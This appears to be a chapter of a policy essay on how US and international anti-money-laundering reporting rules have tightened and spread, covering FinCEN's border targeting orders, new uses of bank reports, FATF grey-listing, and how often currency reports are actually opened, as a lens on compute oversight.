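Both courts blocked the order for some businesses while the cases continued. In May 2025 the District Court for the Western District of Texas protected the firms that had sued. Judge Biery thought the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment. In 1974 the Supreme Court had upheld reporting of abnormally large cash transactions, and he declined to extend that decision to everyday transactions of $200. He also doubted that the order would work. According to a report in FinCEN's files, moving $1 million would take about 2,564 remittances of the average size, $390, and cartels used Chinese money launderers and cryptocurrency instead. A second Texas judge, in El Paso, adopted Biery's reasoning for another group of firms, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*.

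Biery's argument about cartels is weaker than it looks, because FinCEN could call it a success if a low threshold made splitting too laborious for them. His better point was that FinCEN had not considered what the cartels would do next, such as using a neighbouring ZIP code or going to Arizona or New Mexico.

The California injunction covered every affected business in the southern part of the state. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in July 2026 by two votes to one. The majority relied on administrative law and avoided the constitutional question. It reasoned that Congress had allowed FinCEN to act by "order", which normally means a decision about specific parties, but FinCEN had in effect written a general rule for a whole category of business, so it should have published a proposal and invited comments first. FinCEN also had to consider the cost to the businesses, and the only evidence that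 it had done so was a heavily redacted draft memo dated "March XX", a date the government's lawyer could not explain. Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he thought the shop had not adequately shown that the order would cause it irreparable harm.

This ruling sets no minimum threshold. FinCEN could presumably try again at $200 if it followed the full procedure and took the costs seriously. Biery's constitutional reasoning would be harder to overcome, but it was a preliminary finding and the government appealed. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025) reported that Jennifer Walker Elrod, one of the appeal judges in that case, suggested at the November 2025 hearing that the choice of ZIP codes was "random". The court had not ruled by early September 2026.

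FinCEN has meanwhile issued three more orders:

| In force | Cash threshold | Area |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 to September 9, 2025 | $200 | 30 ZIP codes in Texas and California |
| September 10, 2025 to March 6, 2026 | $1,000 | The same, plus more of Texas and two Arizona counties |
| March 7 to September 2, 2026 | $1,000 | The same, plus more Arizona counties and parts of New Mexico |
| September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 | $1,000 | Parts of Texas and New Mexico only |

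The increase to $1,000 was meant to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. It probably did for many of them, since an average remittance of $390 is above the first threshold but well below the second.

The latest order is in force until March 2027 and leaves out California and Arizona. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represents Gomez Escobar and the Texas businesses, says that FinCEN is keeping the programme only in states where appeals courts have not yet ruled. Texas firms with injunctions are exempt. FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) also encourages businesses to file SARs on customers who try to stay below $1,000, so FinCEN evidently expects some people to try to avoid the new threshold.

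### How much of this did evasion cause?

Evasion is the main explanation for the older rules. Adding up a day's deposits and banning structuring make little sense except as responses to people splitting their deposits. The identity checks on cashier's cheques close an obvious way around the cash report. Congress created the targeting orders because launderers were staying below the threshold. The transfer records, however, serve mainly to trace money. SARs cover structuring and many other kinds of suspicious behaviour, so banks would probably have to file them even if nobody split deposits.

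The 2025 order is harder to classify. The law allows such an order either to prevent evasion or to carry out the general purposes of the BSA, and FinCEN cited both. In its memo, FinCEN gave structuring as the reason for choosing $200. But people had been splitting cash for decades, so structuring can't explain why FinCEN acted in March 2025. The more immediate cause was a presidential order a few weeks earlier that led the government to designate several drug cartels as terrorist organisations. When FinCEN renewed the programme in September 2026, it spoke of stopping the flow of drugs and giving investigators leads on the cartels, but didn't mention structuring.

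FinCEN's choice of ZIP codes isn't clear evidence of evasion either. It selected ones near the border that had many CTRs for their population. Those reports cover customers who openly moved more than $10,000, and Biery could not see how they indicated a problem with $200 transactions. One ZIP code on the list, in the border town of Eagle Pass, had only 25 reports in 2024 for almost 57,000 people.

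FinCEN has a reasonable answer to the complaint that it lacked evidence. Nobody routinely reports cash transactions below $10,000, so it is hard to measure how many are split without first lowering the threshold somewhere, and a temporary order in a few areas is one way to do that. But this reasoning only justifies an experiment that has a plan for using the results, and the government conceded in court that it didn't know whether FinCEN had the capacity to act on the new reports. FinCEN could also have looked first at the SARs that money services businesses already file on suspected structuring of $2,000 or more.

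The spread of the orders looks more like the ratchet. The first one covered scattered ZIP codes, and customers could avoid it by driving for five minutes. The Texas businesses told the court that criminals could go to Arizona or New Mexico. FinCEN added parts of Arizona four months later and parts of New Mexico in March 2026. These additions are consistent with trying to stop people from moving out of reach, though FinCEN may have had other reasons. The courts then made it harder to continue, and FinCEN withdrew from California and Arizona.

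Evasion led to many new duties on small transactions, but in more than 50 years the Treasury has not lowered the nationwide cash threshold in response. Perhaps the Treasury saw no need, since inflation made the threshold stricter every year without anyone having to propose a lower figure or defend it in court.

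## How did rules against tax evasion and drug money come to serve terrorism, sanctions and other purposes?

Purpose expansion is the use of a reporting system or its data for aims other than those it was created for. Step 4 of the ratchet argument predicts this. American financial reporting has taken on several new purposes since 1970, and most of them followed changes in political priorities rather than evasion of the existing rules. How far this counts as expansion is debatable, because Congress described the original purpose very broadly.

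### A purpose with few limits

The hearings before the 1970 law were mostly about secret foreign accounts, but the law was much broader. Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of purpose*, the government may require reports and records that have "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2000) uses almost the same words about the records banks keep.

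The clause covers any crime, including crimes that Congress had not yet created when it passed the law. If it had mentioned only foreign accounts or tax, later officials would have needed Congress's permission to use the reports against drug dealers.

Drug enforcement therefore needed no change to the clause. The 1986 law against money laundering, part of a larger anti-drug act, made handling the proceeds of drug sales an offence separate from selling the drugs. The reports banks were already filing became evidence of the new offence.

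A system can also acquire a new purpose when another agency gets access to the data, or when officials search old reports for something the banks did not have in mind when filing them. These changes affect customers differently, though critics often treat them as the same thing. Adding a new crime to the rules mainly affects people who commit it. Wider access lets more officials read a report about someone who may have done nothing wrong, and searching for something new can make an innocent detail on a form look suspicious.

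| Year | Added purpose | Trigger | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drug money | Campaign against drugs | New crimes; purpose clause unchanged |
| 2001 | Terrorism and intelligence | September 11 attacks | Purpose clause amended; new powers to search for named people |
| 2021 | Fraud and national security, stated expressly | General overhaul of the rules | Purpose clause rewritten |
| 2026 | Unauthorised employment and immigration status | Presidential immigration policy | Executive order and guidance; no new statute |

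### Why terrorism fits badly

The Patriot Act added "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism" to the uses listed in the purpose clause. This brought in intelligence analysts, whose questions differ from those of criminal investigators. An investigator normally looks for evidence of an offence, while an analyst may look for connections between people whom nobody suspects of one.

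*Title 31* of the U.S. Code gives FinCEN the job of combining its reports with other agencies' records and with public and private information. FinCEN passes the results to law enforcement agencies at home and abroad.

Money laundering makes the proceeds of a crime appear legitimate, so a bank can look for money whose origin the customer cannot explain. In terrorist financing, the money often moves before the crime takes place and may come from a legal source.

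Suppose a man saves $4,000 from legally earned wages, sends $600 to a friend abroad and spends the rest on a rented van and supplies for an attack. The amounts are below both the $10,000 cash threshold and the $5,000 minimum for a bank's suspicious activity report (SAR). His intention distinguishes him from other customers, but his bank cannot see it, so the bank has to rely on clues about him, such as his contacts, travel and purchases.

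Such clues produce many false alarms. Imagine a bank with 10 million customers, 10 of whom are planning attacks, and a screening rule that catches 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other customers (all invented figures). The rule flags about 10,000 innocent people, and the chance that a flagged customer is a plotter is

9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09 percent

A search for money launderers also produces false alarms, but launderers are more common and usually have to move large or unexplained sums.

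Anthony (2026), a Cato Institute researcher who testified to a House subcommittee, reported that terrorism accounted for 0.013 percent of SARs. At that rate, about 600 of the 4.8 million SARs filed in fiscal year 2025 would concern terrorism. He found that the most common reasons for filing were doubt about where the money came from and transactions below the $10,000 threshold. The reports may still be useful against terrorism despite the low share, because attacks are rare, a single report could matter a great deal, and a bank might report a plotter under a different heading.

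Banks can do more when the government gives them a name. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, they search their records for names the government sends and have two weeks to report a match. No judge has to approve the search, and the amount of money the person has doesn't matter.

### Sanctions and overlapping priorities

Sanctions forbid Americans to deal with particular people, companies or governments. To comply, a bank also has to know who its customers are. If it has already verified their identities for anti-money-laundering purposes, it can check their names against a sanctions list at little extra cost.

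FinCEN's whistleblower programme now pays for certain tips about violations of both the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions statute. The national priorities FinCEN published in June 2021 include fraud, terrorist financing, drug trafficking and human smuggling. They also include corruption and the financing of weapons proliferation, which the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had already added to its international standards.

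These categories can also overlap. Since the government designated several drug cartels as terrorist organisations in 2025, moving their money can count as financing terrorism as well as laundering drug proceeds. In a joint advisory with bank regulators, FinCEN (2026) warned that the wages of unauthorised workers can sometimes help finance criminal organisations, some of which are now on the terrorist list.

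### From payroll fraud to immigration status

That advisory followed a May 2026 executive order, *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (Federal Register, 2026), which instructed the Treasury to warn banks about unauthorised workers and their employers. The order also told the Treasury to propose rules within 90 days that would preserve banks' authority to ask about immigration status when other signs of risk justified it. FinCEN's proposal on companies' beneficial owners closely resembles this second instruction.

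Much of the advisory concerns tax evasion, one of the oldest purposes of the BSA. In the scheme it describes, a building contractor writes cheques to a shell company for work the company never did. The shell company's owner cashes the cheques, keeps 4 to 10 percent and pays the contractor's workers in cash, and nobody pays payroll tax. Two people who ran such a business cashed about $89 million in cheques and cost the government more than $38 million. FinCEN warned banks about these schemes in 2023, and it calculates that banks reported over $2.5 billion in related suspicious activity in 2025.

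The attention to the workers themselves is newer. The Internal Revenue Service issues an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) to foreigners who have to deal with the tax system but cannot get a Social Security number. FinCEN and the regulators encourage banks to consider whether a customer's use of an ITIN is a risk factor. One of the 18 red flags is a person in an industry such as farming or construction who opens an account with an ITIN and uses the account for little except sending money abroad. Such a person may not have evaded any tax, since people get ITINs in order to pay it.

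FinCEN asks banks to put a set phrase in any SAR connected with the advisory, which makes these reports easy to retrieve. It also encourages banks to send tips about employers directly to Immigration and Customs Enforcement. But it cautions that no single red flag proves anything and that the flags create no new legal obligations.

A week after the advisory, the Treasury widened a Patriot Act programme through which banks exchange information about customers they suspect. Banks may now share this information in real time and for more reasons, including flags historically linked to immigration status, according to ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026), an Associated Press report. So one bank's suspicion about an ITIN holder could reach other banks before any official had investigated it.

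Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told bankers that the advisory "does not ask banks to become immigration officers". Anthony replied that the administration was trying to get as close to that line as it could. The advisory's text is consistent with both descriptions. According to the International Business Times' *Trump Executive Order Directs Banks to Flag Non-Citizen ITIN Use* (2026), the administration had considered making banks collect citizenship information from all customers, but dropped the idea after bank executives warned that it would be expensive and that millions of people would lose their accounts.

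Encouragement can still affect how banks behave. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory* that banks, especially smaller ones, were unsure what regulators would now expect. Banks already have reason to report when in doubt, so some will probably file more reports.

The new purpose may also interfere with the older ones. Immigration advocates warned that requiring banks to collect citizenship information would drive undocumented immigrants out of the banking system. If the present measures have a milder version of that effect, more wages and remittances will move in cash, and tax and drug investigators will lose records they have now.

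### Bank data after January 6

The most disputed example of officials using bank data for new purposes followed the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. According to *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), an interim report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority staff, Bank of America gave the FBI, without a warrant or subpoena, a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area between January 5 and 7. George Hill, a retired FBI analyst, testified that the list put at the top anyone who had ever used one of the bank's cards to buy a firearm, no matter where.

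Hill's former supervisor, Joseph Bonavolonta, confirmed that the FBI's Boston office had received such data. He remembered criteria such as hotel bookings, plane tickets and purchases at gun shops around January 6 or the presidential inauguration, so the list may have been narrower than the one Hill described. Steven Jensen, who ran the FBI's domestic terrorism operations section, said he had the data removed because it contained no allegations of federal crimes.

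The testimony and the documents also conflict on who started the search. Hill and Jensen both said the bank acted on its own. But the House Judiciary Committee obtained emails in which an FBI official proposed discussing SARs with the bank on January 15, and it says the FBI then sent the bank search terms. The bank made a filing in response, and the committee concluded in a letter to the Treasury that this was probably a SAR.

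The committee subpoenaed the filing, but the bank refused to produce it, saying the BSA and related laws forbade disclosure. The committee's estimate that the filing covered "potentially thousands" of customers is therefore hard to check. SARs are kept secret to stop banks from warning suspects, but here the secrecy also kept Congress from examining what officials had requested.

The report also says that federal officials suggested banks search messages on Zelle, a payment service, for "MAGA" and "TRUMP". It says FinCEN circulated material on using merchant codes, the labels that card companies give to types of shop, to find purchases of small arms or purchases at sporting goods shops. Papers, Please!'s *Public/private partnerships for financial surveillance* (2024) reproduces an email in which FinCEN forwarded one bank's list of vendors at airports, railway stations and bus stops around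 Washington. Someone who had only bought a sandwich on the way to a lawful demonstration could match that list.

In April 2024, the House Judiciary Committee told the Treasury that further testimony suggested other institutions had filed SARs in coordination with officials. In its second report, that December, the committee concluded that SARs and currency transaction reports were "no longer inherently tied to combating financial crime" (quoted in The Federalist, 2024).

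The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the committee that businesses often share information about possible crimes. He said that field offices had received the Bank of America data for information only, and that the FBI had recalled it "to avoid even the appearance of any kind of overreach". The Treasury pointed to the legal duty to report suspicious transactions and to the rules that keep SARs confidential. Democrats at a March 2024 hearing opposed the committee majority's case, though the main account of their position here comes from a hostile writer. Piper (2024), in *Democrats support politically motivated financial surveillance even at expense of abortion rights*, had the impression that they worried more about investigators losing access to bank data than about states using it to trace women who had abortions.

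The documents support the claim that officials encouraged searches of customers who were not individually under suspicion. They are weaker evidence for the committee's larger claim of surveillance aimed at millions of conservatives, because circulating search terms does not show how many banks used them or how many customers the banks reported. The passages the committee quotes from an FBI intelligence report mostly describe beliefs that might move people who are already violent extremists to act, though the committee reads the report as treating common conservative opinions as signs of extremism. But a bank sees only a payment to a gun shop or a political slogan in a message, and cannot easily separate the few customers planning violence from the many who are not.

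### Did Congress agree to this?

Defenders of a shared system argue that it saves money, because a bank can verify a customer's identity once instead of separately for the tax authorities, the drug agency and the officials who enforce sanctions. Crimes also overlap, as the payroll schemes show, so an investigator who could use a report only for the offence that prompted it would have to ignore evidence of others.

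Defenders can add that Congress approved the main extensions. It created the laundering offences in 1986, passed a provision on suspicious transactions in 1992 that was not limited to particular crimes, and added intelligence and terrorism to the purpose clause in 2001. Even the 2026 advisory has a basis in statute, because hiring unauthorised workers has been illegal since 1986.

Congress also wrote exceptions into the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which limits federal access to bank records. A bank may volunteer information that could be relevant to a possible violation of law, and it is not liable to the customer for doing so. Another exception lets the FBI obtain records without the usual legal process if it certifies that it wants them for foreign intelligence purposes to protect against international terrorism.

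This defence is strongest for terrorism, where Congress debated the new purpose and wrote it into law. It is weaker for immigration, because Congress has not voted on using bank reports to look for workers without legal status. The president and the Treasury acted under broad powers Congress had granted decades earlier for other reasons. The defence is weaker still for the searches after January 6 if, as the committee believes, officials supplied the search criteria and received the results as reports of the bank's own suspicions.

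Even with Congress's approval, the change may still be unfair to people whose information is already in the system. Someone who gave a bank an ITIN ten years ago to open an account and pay tax could not have known that regulators would later suggest treating the number as a sign of risk.

Purpose expansion matters to the ratchet argument partly because it does not depend on evasion. The 2001 and 2026 changes increased scrutiny of people with small accounts even though those people had not been splitting deposits or avoiding reports. A reporting system that already holds data officials want for another purpose can therefore reach further into private life even if the earlier steps of the argument fail.

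## How does the Financial Action Task Force push countries to tighten their rules?

Governments also press each other to extend financial reporting, mainly through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and assesses countries against them. FATF publishes its assessments, and banks and investors then decide how cautiously to treat the country concerned. It cannot fine banks or order governments to pass laws, and a government that ignores it breaks no treaty, but that country's banks may find it harder to do business abroad.

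### Standards without a treaty

Ministers of the member governments established FATF in 1989, according to Asianet Newsable's *FATF removes Algeria, Namibia; adds Bosnia, Iraq to monitoring list* (2026). Its decision-making body, the plenary, meets three times a year. FATF (2026) lists 38 countries and territories as members, including the United States, China, India and most large European economies. Nine regional bodies apply FATF's standards to countries that are not members.

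The standards are 40 Recommendations describing the laws, institutions and powers a country should have. Under one, governments should make sure investigators can find out who owns a company. Another covers the information about sender and recipient that travels with a payment, as does the American rule on transfers of $3,000 or more. FATF consulted the public on guidance for this payment transparency Recommendation in June 2026.

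A FATF Recommendation has no legal force until a country writes it into its own law. *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that American banks' obligations come from US law, regulations and sanctions, regardless of FATF's view of a country.

FATF's standards have expanded much as American law has. They now cover the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation as well as money laundering, and they apply to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and the firms that deal in them. In October 2026 the plenary agreed to review countries with large virtual-asset sectors and to follow up faster with those that fall short, because criminals increasingly use these assets for fraud, laundering and sanctions evasion. The ratchet argument predicts a similar displacement.

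Fraud is another growing priority. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the same plenary approved a study of scam compounds, and that FATF will then examine how its existing tools could work against fraud more broadly. American officials have similarly looked for new uses for bank reports.

### Grading a country

FATF checks countries through mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries review a government's laws and how it applies them. In November 2025 a team from six FATF members and one regional body spent three weeks in Canada. The team held more than 80 sessions and interviewed roughly 700 people from government and business, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). The resulting report is 400 pages long.

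The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that the evaluators give two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they compare the country's laws and institutions with each Recommendation. They rate the country compliant if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if the shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate, and non-compliant if they are major. For effectiveness, they judge how well the system works in practice against 11 goals, called Immediate Outcomes, and rate each high, substantial, moderate or low. A government that passes a good law but never enforces it can therefore do well on the first set and badly on the second. The methodology that FATF adopted in 2022 puts more weight on effectiveness and on the particular risks a country faces.

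The plenary discusses and adopts the report, which then goes through a further review for quality and consistency before publication. FATF also decides whether to track the country's progress through regular follow-up or the more intensive enhanced follow-up.

The American evaluation took place in March 2026, and FATF published it on December 1. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a commentary by a writer on offshore finance, summarises the ratings. They make an interesting comparison with Canada's:

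| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 6 | 9 |
| Outcomes rated moderate | 5 | 0 |
| Outcomes rated low | 0 | 2 |
| Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | 36 | 30 |
| Follow-up | Regular | Enhanced |

The United States achieved more of the goals but received the stricter follow-up, possibly because of its two low ratings, its weaker technical score, or both. Its good results in most areas did not make up for the gaps in a few.

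Canada and the United States each have three years to carry out a list of Key Recommended Actions, and Canada's list has 12. The evaluators found similar gaps in the two countries' rules. Canada does not apply its anti-money-laundering law to the legal profession, and the United States does not place comprehensive duties on lawyers, accountants, estate agents or firms that set up companies and trusts. If the two governments close these gaps, people who hire a lawyer or buy a house will face some of the checks that bank customers face now.

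### Onto the grey list and off it

A country with serious weaknesses may be placed on FATF's list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. Enhanced follow-up does not put a country on this list. A grey-listed government has committed to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF checks its progress. The black list is for countries with more serious weaknesses, and FATF asks its members to take extra precautions against those countries.

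Côte d'Ivoire recently went through the whole process. FATF put it on the grey list on October 25, 2024, after finding weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement.

Over the next 20 months, Côte d'Ivoire strengthened its supervision of banks and other financial institutions and made information about company ownership easier to get. Its police made more use of financial intelligence. The authorities investigated and prosecuted more cases of money laundering and terrorist financing, and cooperated more with investigators abroad. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) describes these changes.

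On June 19, 2026, FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan. Before FATF could end the listing, assessors had to visit and confirm that the government was carrying out the reforms and could keep them up. The visit confirmed both, and FATF removed the country on October 30, two years after listing it. Côte d'Ivoire will continue to work with GIABA, the regional body for West Africa, to maintain the reforms.

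The visit matters for the ratchet argument because the assessors check whether the new measures will last. A government that planned to drop them after leaving the list would have to hide that plan from the assessors and could end up on the list again.

Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the Task Force's grey list on the same day. Monaco, though a rich country, was on the list for about 28 months, from June 2024.

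The rest of the year brought several other changes. In February FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, as Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) reported. In June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), a notice from one of New Zealand's supervisors. That left 22 names in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The October plenary removed four and added none, which leaves 18:

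- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- **Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands
- **Europe:** Bosnia and Herzegovina

FATF warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly and would face further steps without tangible improvements by February 2027. The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It asks for closer checks on Myanmar in proportion to the risk, but may call for countermeasures there too if the country has not made more progress by February.

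None of the 18 grey-listed places is a FATF member in its own right, although the British Virgin Islands are a territory of one, the United Kingdom. Members may go easy on each other, or they may avoid listing because many of them are large or rich countries that can afford better supervision. A list from a single date isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Why governments comply

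The grey list puts pressure on governments because foreign banks read it. Suppose a shop owner in Kenya wants to pay a supplier in dollars. Her bank will probably send the payment through a correspondent account, which a bank holds with another bank to make payments abroad. American rules require banks to assess the risks of such accounts, and FinCEN tells them to have controls that can detect laundering through them. One risk they must consider is the quality of the anti-money-laundering system in the foreign bank's home country.

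When FATF puts a country on its grey list, it in effect does part of banks' risk assessment for them. With Kenya on the list, an American bank might ask a Kenyan customer more questions about each payment, charge more for the account or close it. Nobody has to coordinate the banks, and the Kenyan government cannot negotiate with each of them. Its most obvious way to reassure them all is to complete the action plan it agreed with FATF.

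This gives a listed government a good reason to comply, but it is harder to establish how much of the compliance the banks cause. Six countries left the grey list in 2026 after completing their plans, so some governments will do the work, and Côte d'Ivoire did it quite quickly. These six cases alone can't show how often listing succeeds, because FATF removes only countries that have done what it asked. A fair estimate would also include the countries that stay on the list for years.

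A government might also have made the same reforms anyway. Canada improved its ratings without being grey-listed. In 2016 it was non-compliant on five Recommendations and partially compliant on six, and by 2026 it was non-compliant on none and partially compliant on four. Fear of the list may have contributed, since some industry experts had suggested that Canada might end up on it after enforcement cases against several of its large banks. But Canada and the officials who run its system have their own reasons to want less money laundering.

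The economic damage is difficult to measure for a similar reason. Investors may avoid Syria, Yemen or Haiti because of war or disorder, which also weaken the government's control over its banks. Investment could therefore be low in a grey-listed country even if the list had no effect. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to compare each listed country with an unlisted one whose economy and politics were developing similarly, and such pairs are hard to find. According to the allAfrica report, removal from the list should ease some of the extra scrutiny of Ivorian payments, but it does not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more foreign capital.

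Iran and North Korea remain on FATF's black list despite facing its strongest measures, which suggests a limit to the method. Threatening a country's access to foreign banks works only if the country has access to lose, and North Korea already does very little business with foreign banks. The government must also value that access more than whatever FATF wants it to change.

### Charities, remittances and poorer countries

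Banks can react more strongly than FATF intends. This is over-compliance, in which a business does more than the rules require in order to protect itself. FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country, and American law does not require it. Suppose a charity that pays for clinics in South Sudan has an account that earns an American bank $3,000 a year, and the usual checks cost $1,000 (all figures here are invented). If the bank responds to the grey list by examining every transfer by hand, and this raises the cost of checks to $4,000, it loses $1,000 a year on the account. The bank can avoid the loss by closing the account, even if nobody there suspects the charity of anything.

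The charity then has to find another bank, which will make much the same calculation. Families who send money home have a similar problem, because each payment is small and earns the bank or remittance firm little.

FATF has acknowledged the danger. In its statements, it asks countries applying stricter checks to Myanmar not to disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charitable work or remittances. It also has a project on the unintended consequences of its standards, which covers charities and people's access to basic financial services.

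These statements give a bank a good argument if a regulator criticises it for keeping the charity as a customer. They are unlikely to decide whether the bank keeps the charity, because they don't change what it earns from the account. The bank is also safer being cautious, as it is with suspicious activity reports.

Critics also worry that governments can use the standards against their opponents. To prevent terrorist financing, a government might require charities to register, disclose their donors and get permission before they accept money from abroad. It could then use those powers to close a human rights group or frighten off its supporters, and tell foreign critics that it was only following international standards. FATF did not design its standards for this, but a law meant as a pretext can be worded very similarly to one that a government needs, so evaluators would have to check which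 groups the government uses it against.

Poorer countries have the most trouble meeting the standards. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president, Giles Thomson, as saying that evaluators gave low ratings to 84 percent of the effectiveness outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries. This is probably partly because much of the cost is fixed. A small country needs trained supervisors, financial investigators and prosecutors just as a large one does, but it has a smaller budget and fewer specialists to hire. Those it assigns to FATF's action plan can't do other work, such as collecting taxes or investigating violent crime.

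One could take the 84 percent as evidence that the standards are too demanding for these countries. FATF could reply that the ratings are accurate, and that criminals will use weak systems wherever they find them. Both may be right, since a country can have a weak system that helps launderers and still have more urgent problems to fix.

In October 2026 the FATF plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, so that they can begin with the most important reforms. This should help governments that would otherwise have to work on dozens of shortcomings at once. But FATF intends to maintain its standards, so the change affects the order and pace of the reforms more than their eventual extent.

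### Why tightening is safer than loosening

The technical ratings measure only how far a country falls short of the Recommendations. A government that requires banks to report every transaction above $500 could get the same top rating as one that does only what the relevant Recommendation asks, while a government that does slightly less than it asks risks a lower rating. Since governments cannot be sure how strictly the evaluators will read a Recommendation, they have a reason to do somewhat more than they think necessary.

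The threat of listing adds to this. Suppose a government believes that the grey list would cost its economy $500 million, and that a new reporting duty on small businesses would reduce the chance of being listed by 5 percentage points (again, both figures are invented). The duty is then worth

0.05 × $500 million = $25 million

If a new duty would cost small businesses $20 million a year, and the government values the risk of a FATF listing that it avoids at $25 million, the benefit exceeds the cost for that year even if the duty never catches a criminal. Repealing an existing duty would save businesses $20 million, but the government would take on a risk it values at $25 million, and ministers would get the blame if FATF listed the country.

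Like purpose expansion, FATF pressure doesn't depend on evasion, and it also makes reporting duties harder to repeal. FATF now asks for measures in proportion to risk, which a government could cite to defend a lighter rule. But the government would have to persuade the evaluators that the risk was low, and it would have less to prove if it kept the stricter rule.

The United States is a recent example of how this process works for a powerful member. In 2016 FATF found "serious gaps" in American investigators' access to information about who owned companies, and it rated the country non-compliant on that Recommendation. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, which required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the rating to largely compliant. According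 to JD Supra, the reasons included the Act and a rule that made banks ask company customers about their owners. Up to this point the process had worked as FATF intended, although it took eight years.

The Treasury then exempted American companies and American owners, first in an interim rule in March 2025 and permanently in August 2026. The evaluators estimated that the remaining duty would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies it was originally meant to cover. They lowered the rating to partially compliant and said the United States had excluded American owners "without a clear-risk based justification". The country received the lowest rating for the effectiveness of its measures on company ownership, as it had in 2016. FATF's recommended actions include ending the exemption for American owners.

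The Treasury made the exemption permanent despite the prospect of a poor rating, five months after the evaluators' visit and two months before the plenary adopted their report. In November the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

The announcement had some basis. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that Thomson called the US system robust, effective and in many ways a world leader, but urged the government to close the gaps on company ownership. The United States also received high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes, so it is very different from a country whose supervision has largely failed. Its absence from the grey list is therefore weak evidence of favouritism.

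A large member can still face consequences for other reasons. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, though Russia is on neither FATF's grey list nor its black list.

Even if FATF did list the United States, the market penalty would probably be weaker than for a small country. A bank in Frankfurt loses little by closing its accounts with Haitian banks, but it can hardly stop dealing in dollars. American officials can therefore loosen a rule and accept the criticism, while a government in Haiti or Kenya that did the same would risk losing foreign banks that its economy needs.

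## What has financial reporting achieved, and at what cost?

The history of bank reporting counts against compute oversight only if the added reporting was not worthwhile. Someone who thinks it prevented a lot of crime with a tolerable burden could expect compute rules to spread in the same way and still welcome them. Nobody has a reliable measure of the crime prevented, so both sides argue from things that are easier to count, such as the reports investigators open and the criminal money authorities seize.

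### How many reports does anyone open?

Banks and other businesses filed more than 167 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million of them through FinCEN's search portal in those years, according to GAO's 2024 audit. In July 2026 Warren Davidson, who chairs a House subcommittee on illicit finance, drew on that audit when he complained that law enforcement looks at only 5.4 percent of CTRs (House Financial Services Committee, *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes*).

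Agencies had had little time to open the newest reports, but even among reports from 2014, they had opened only 7.6 percent by the end of fiscal year 2023. A larger problem is that the 5.4 percent omits the copies that some agencies download into their own systems. GAO could add those only for fiscal year 2023, when agencies opened roughly 4 million of the ten years' reports by either route, or less than 3 percent. The share opened by any route over the whole decade is therefore probably higher than Davidson's figure. GAO nevertheless concluded that law enforcement never opens most CTRs.

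Opening a report is also a rough sign of using it. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. But the portal's search results show some details of each report, and investigators who read only those do not appear in the figures.

A low percentage would matter more if investigators were supposed to read every CTR. They mostly use the reports as a database, searching for a suspect's name to see what comes up. Like a telephone directory, it can be useful even if most entries are never looked up. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60 percent replied. It estimated that 96 percent had used CTRs between January 2021 and January 2024, that 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and that 47 percent searched them as standard practice in every case. But most people don't mind being listed in a telephone directory, and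 the government needs a better reason than a directory does to keep millions of records of people's lawful cash transactions.

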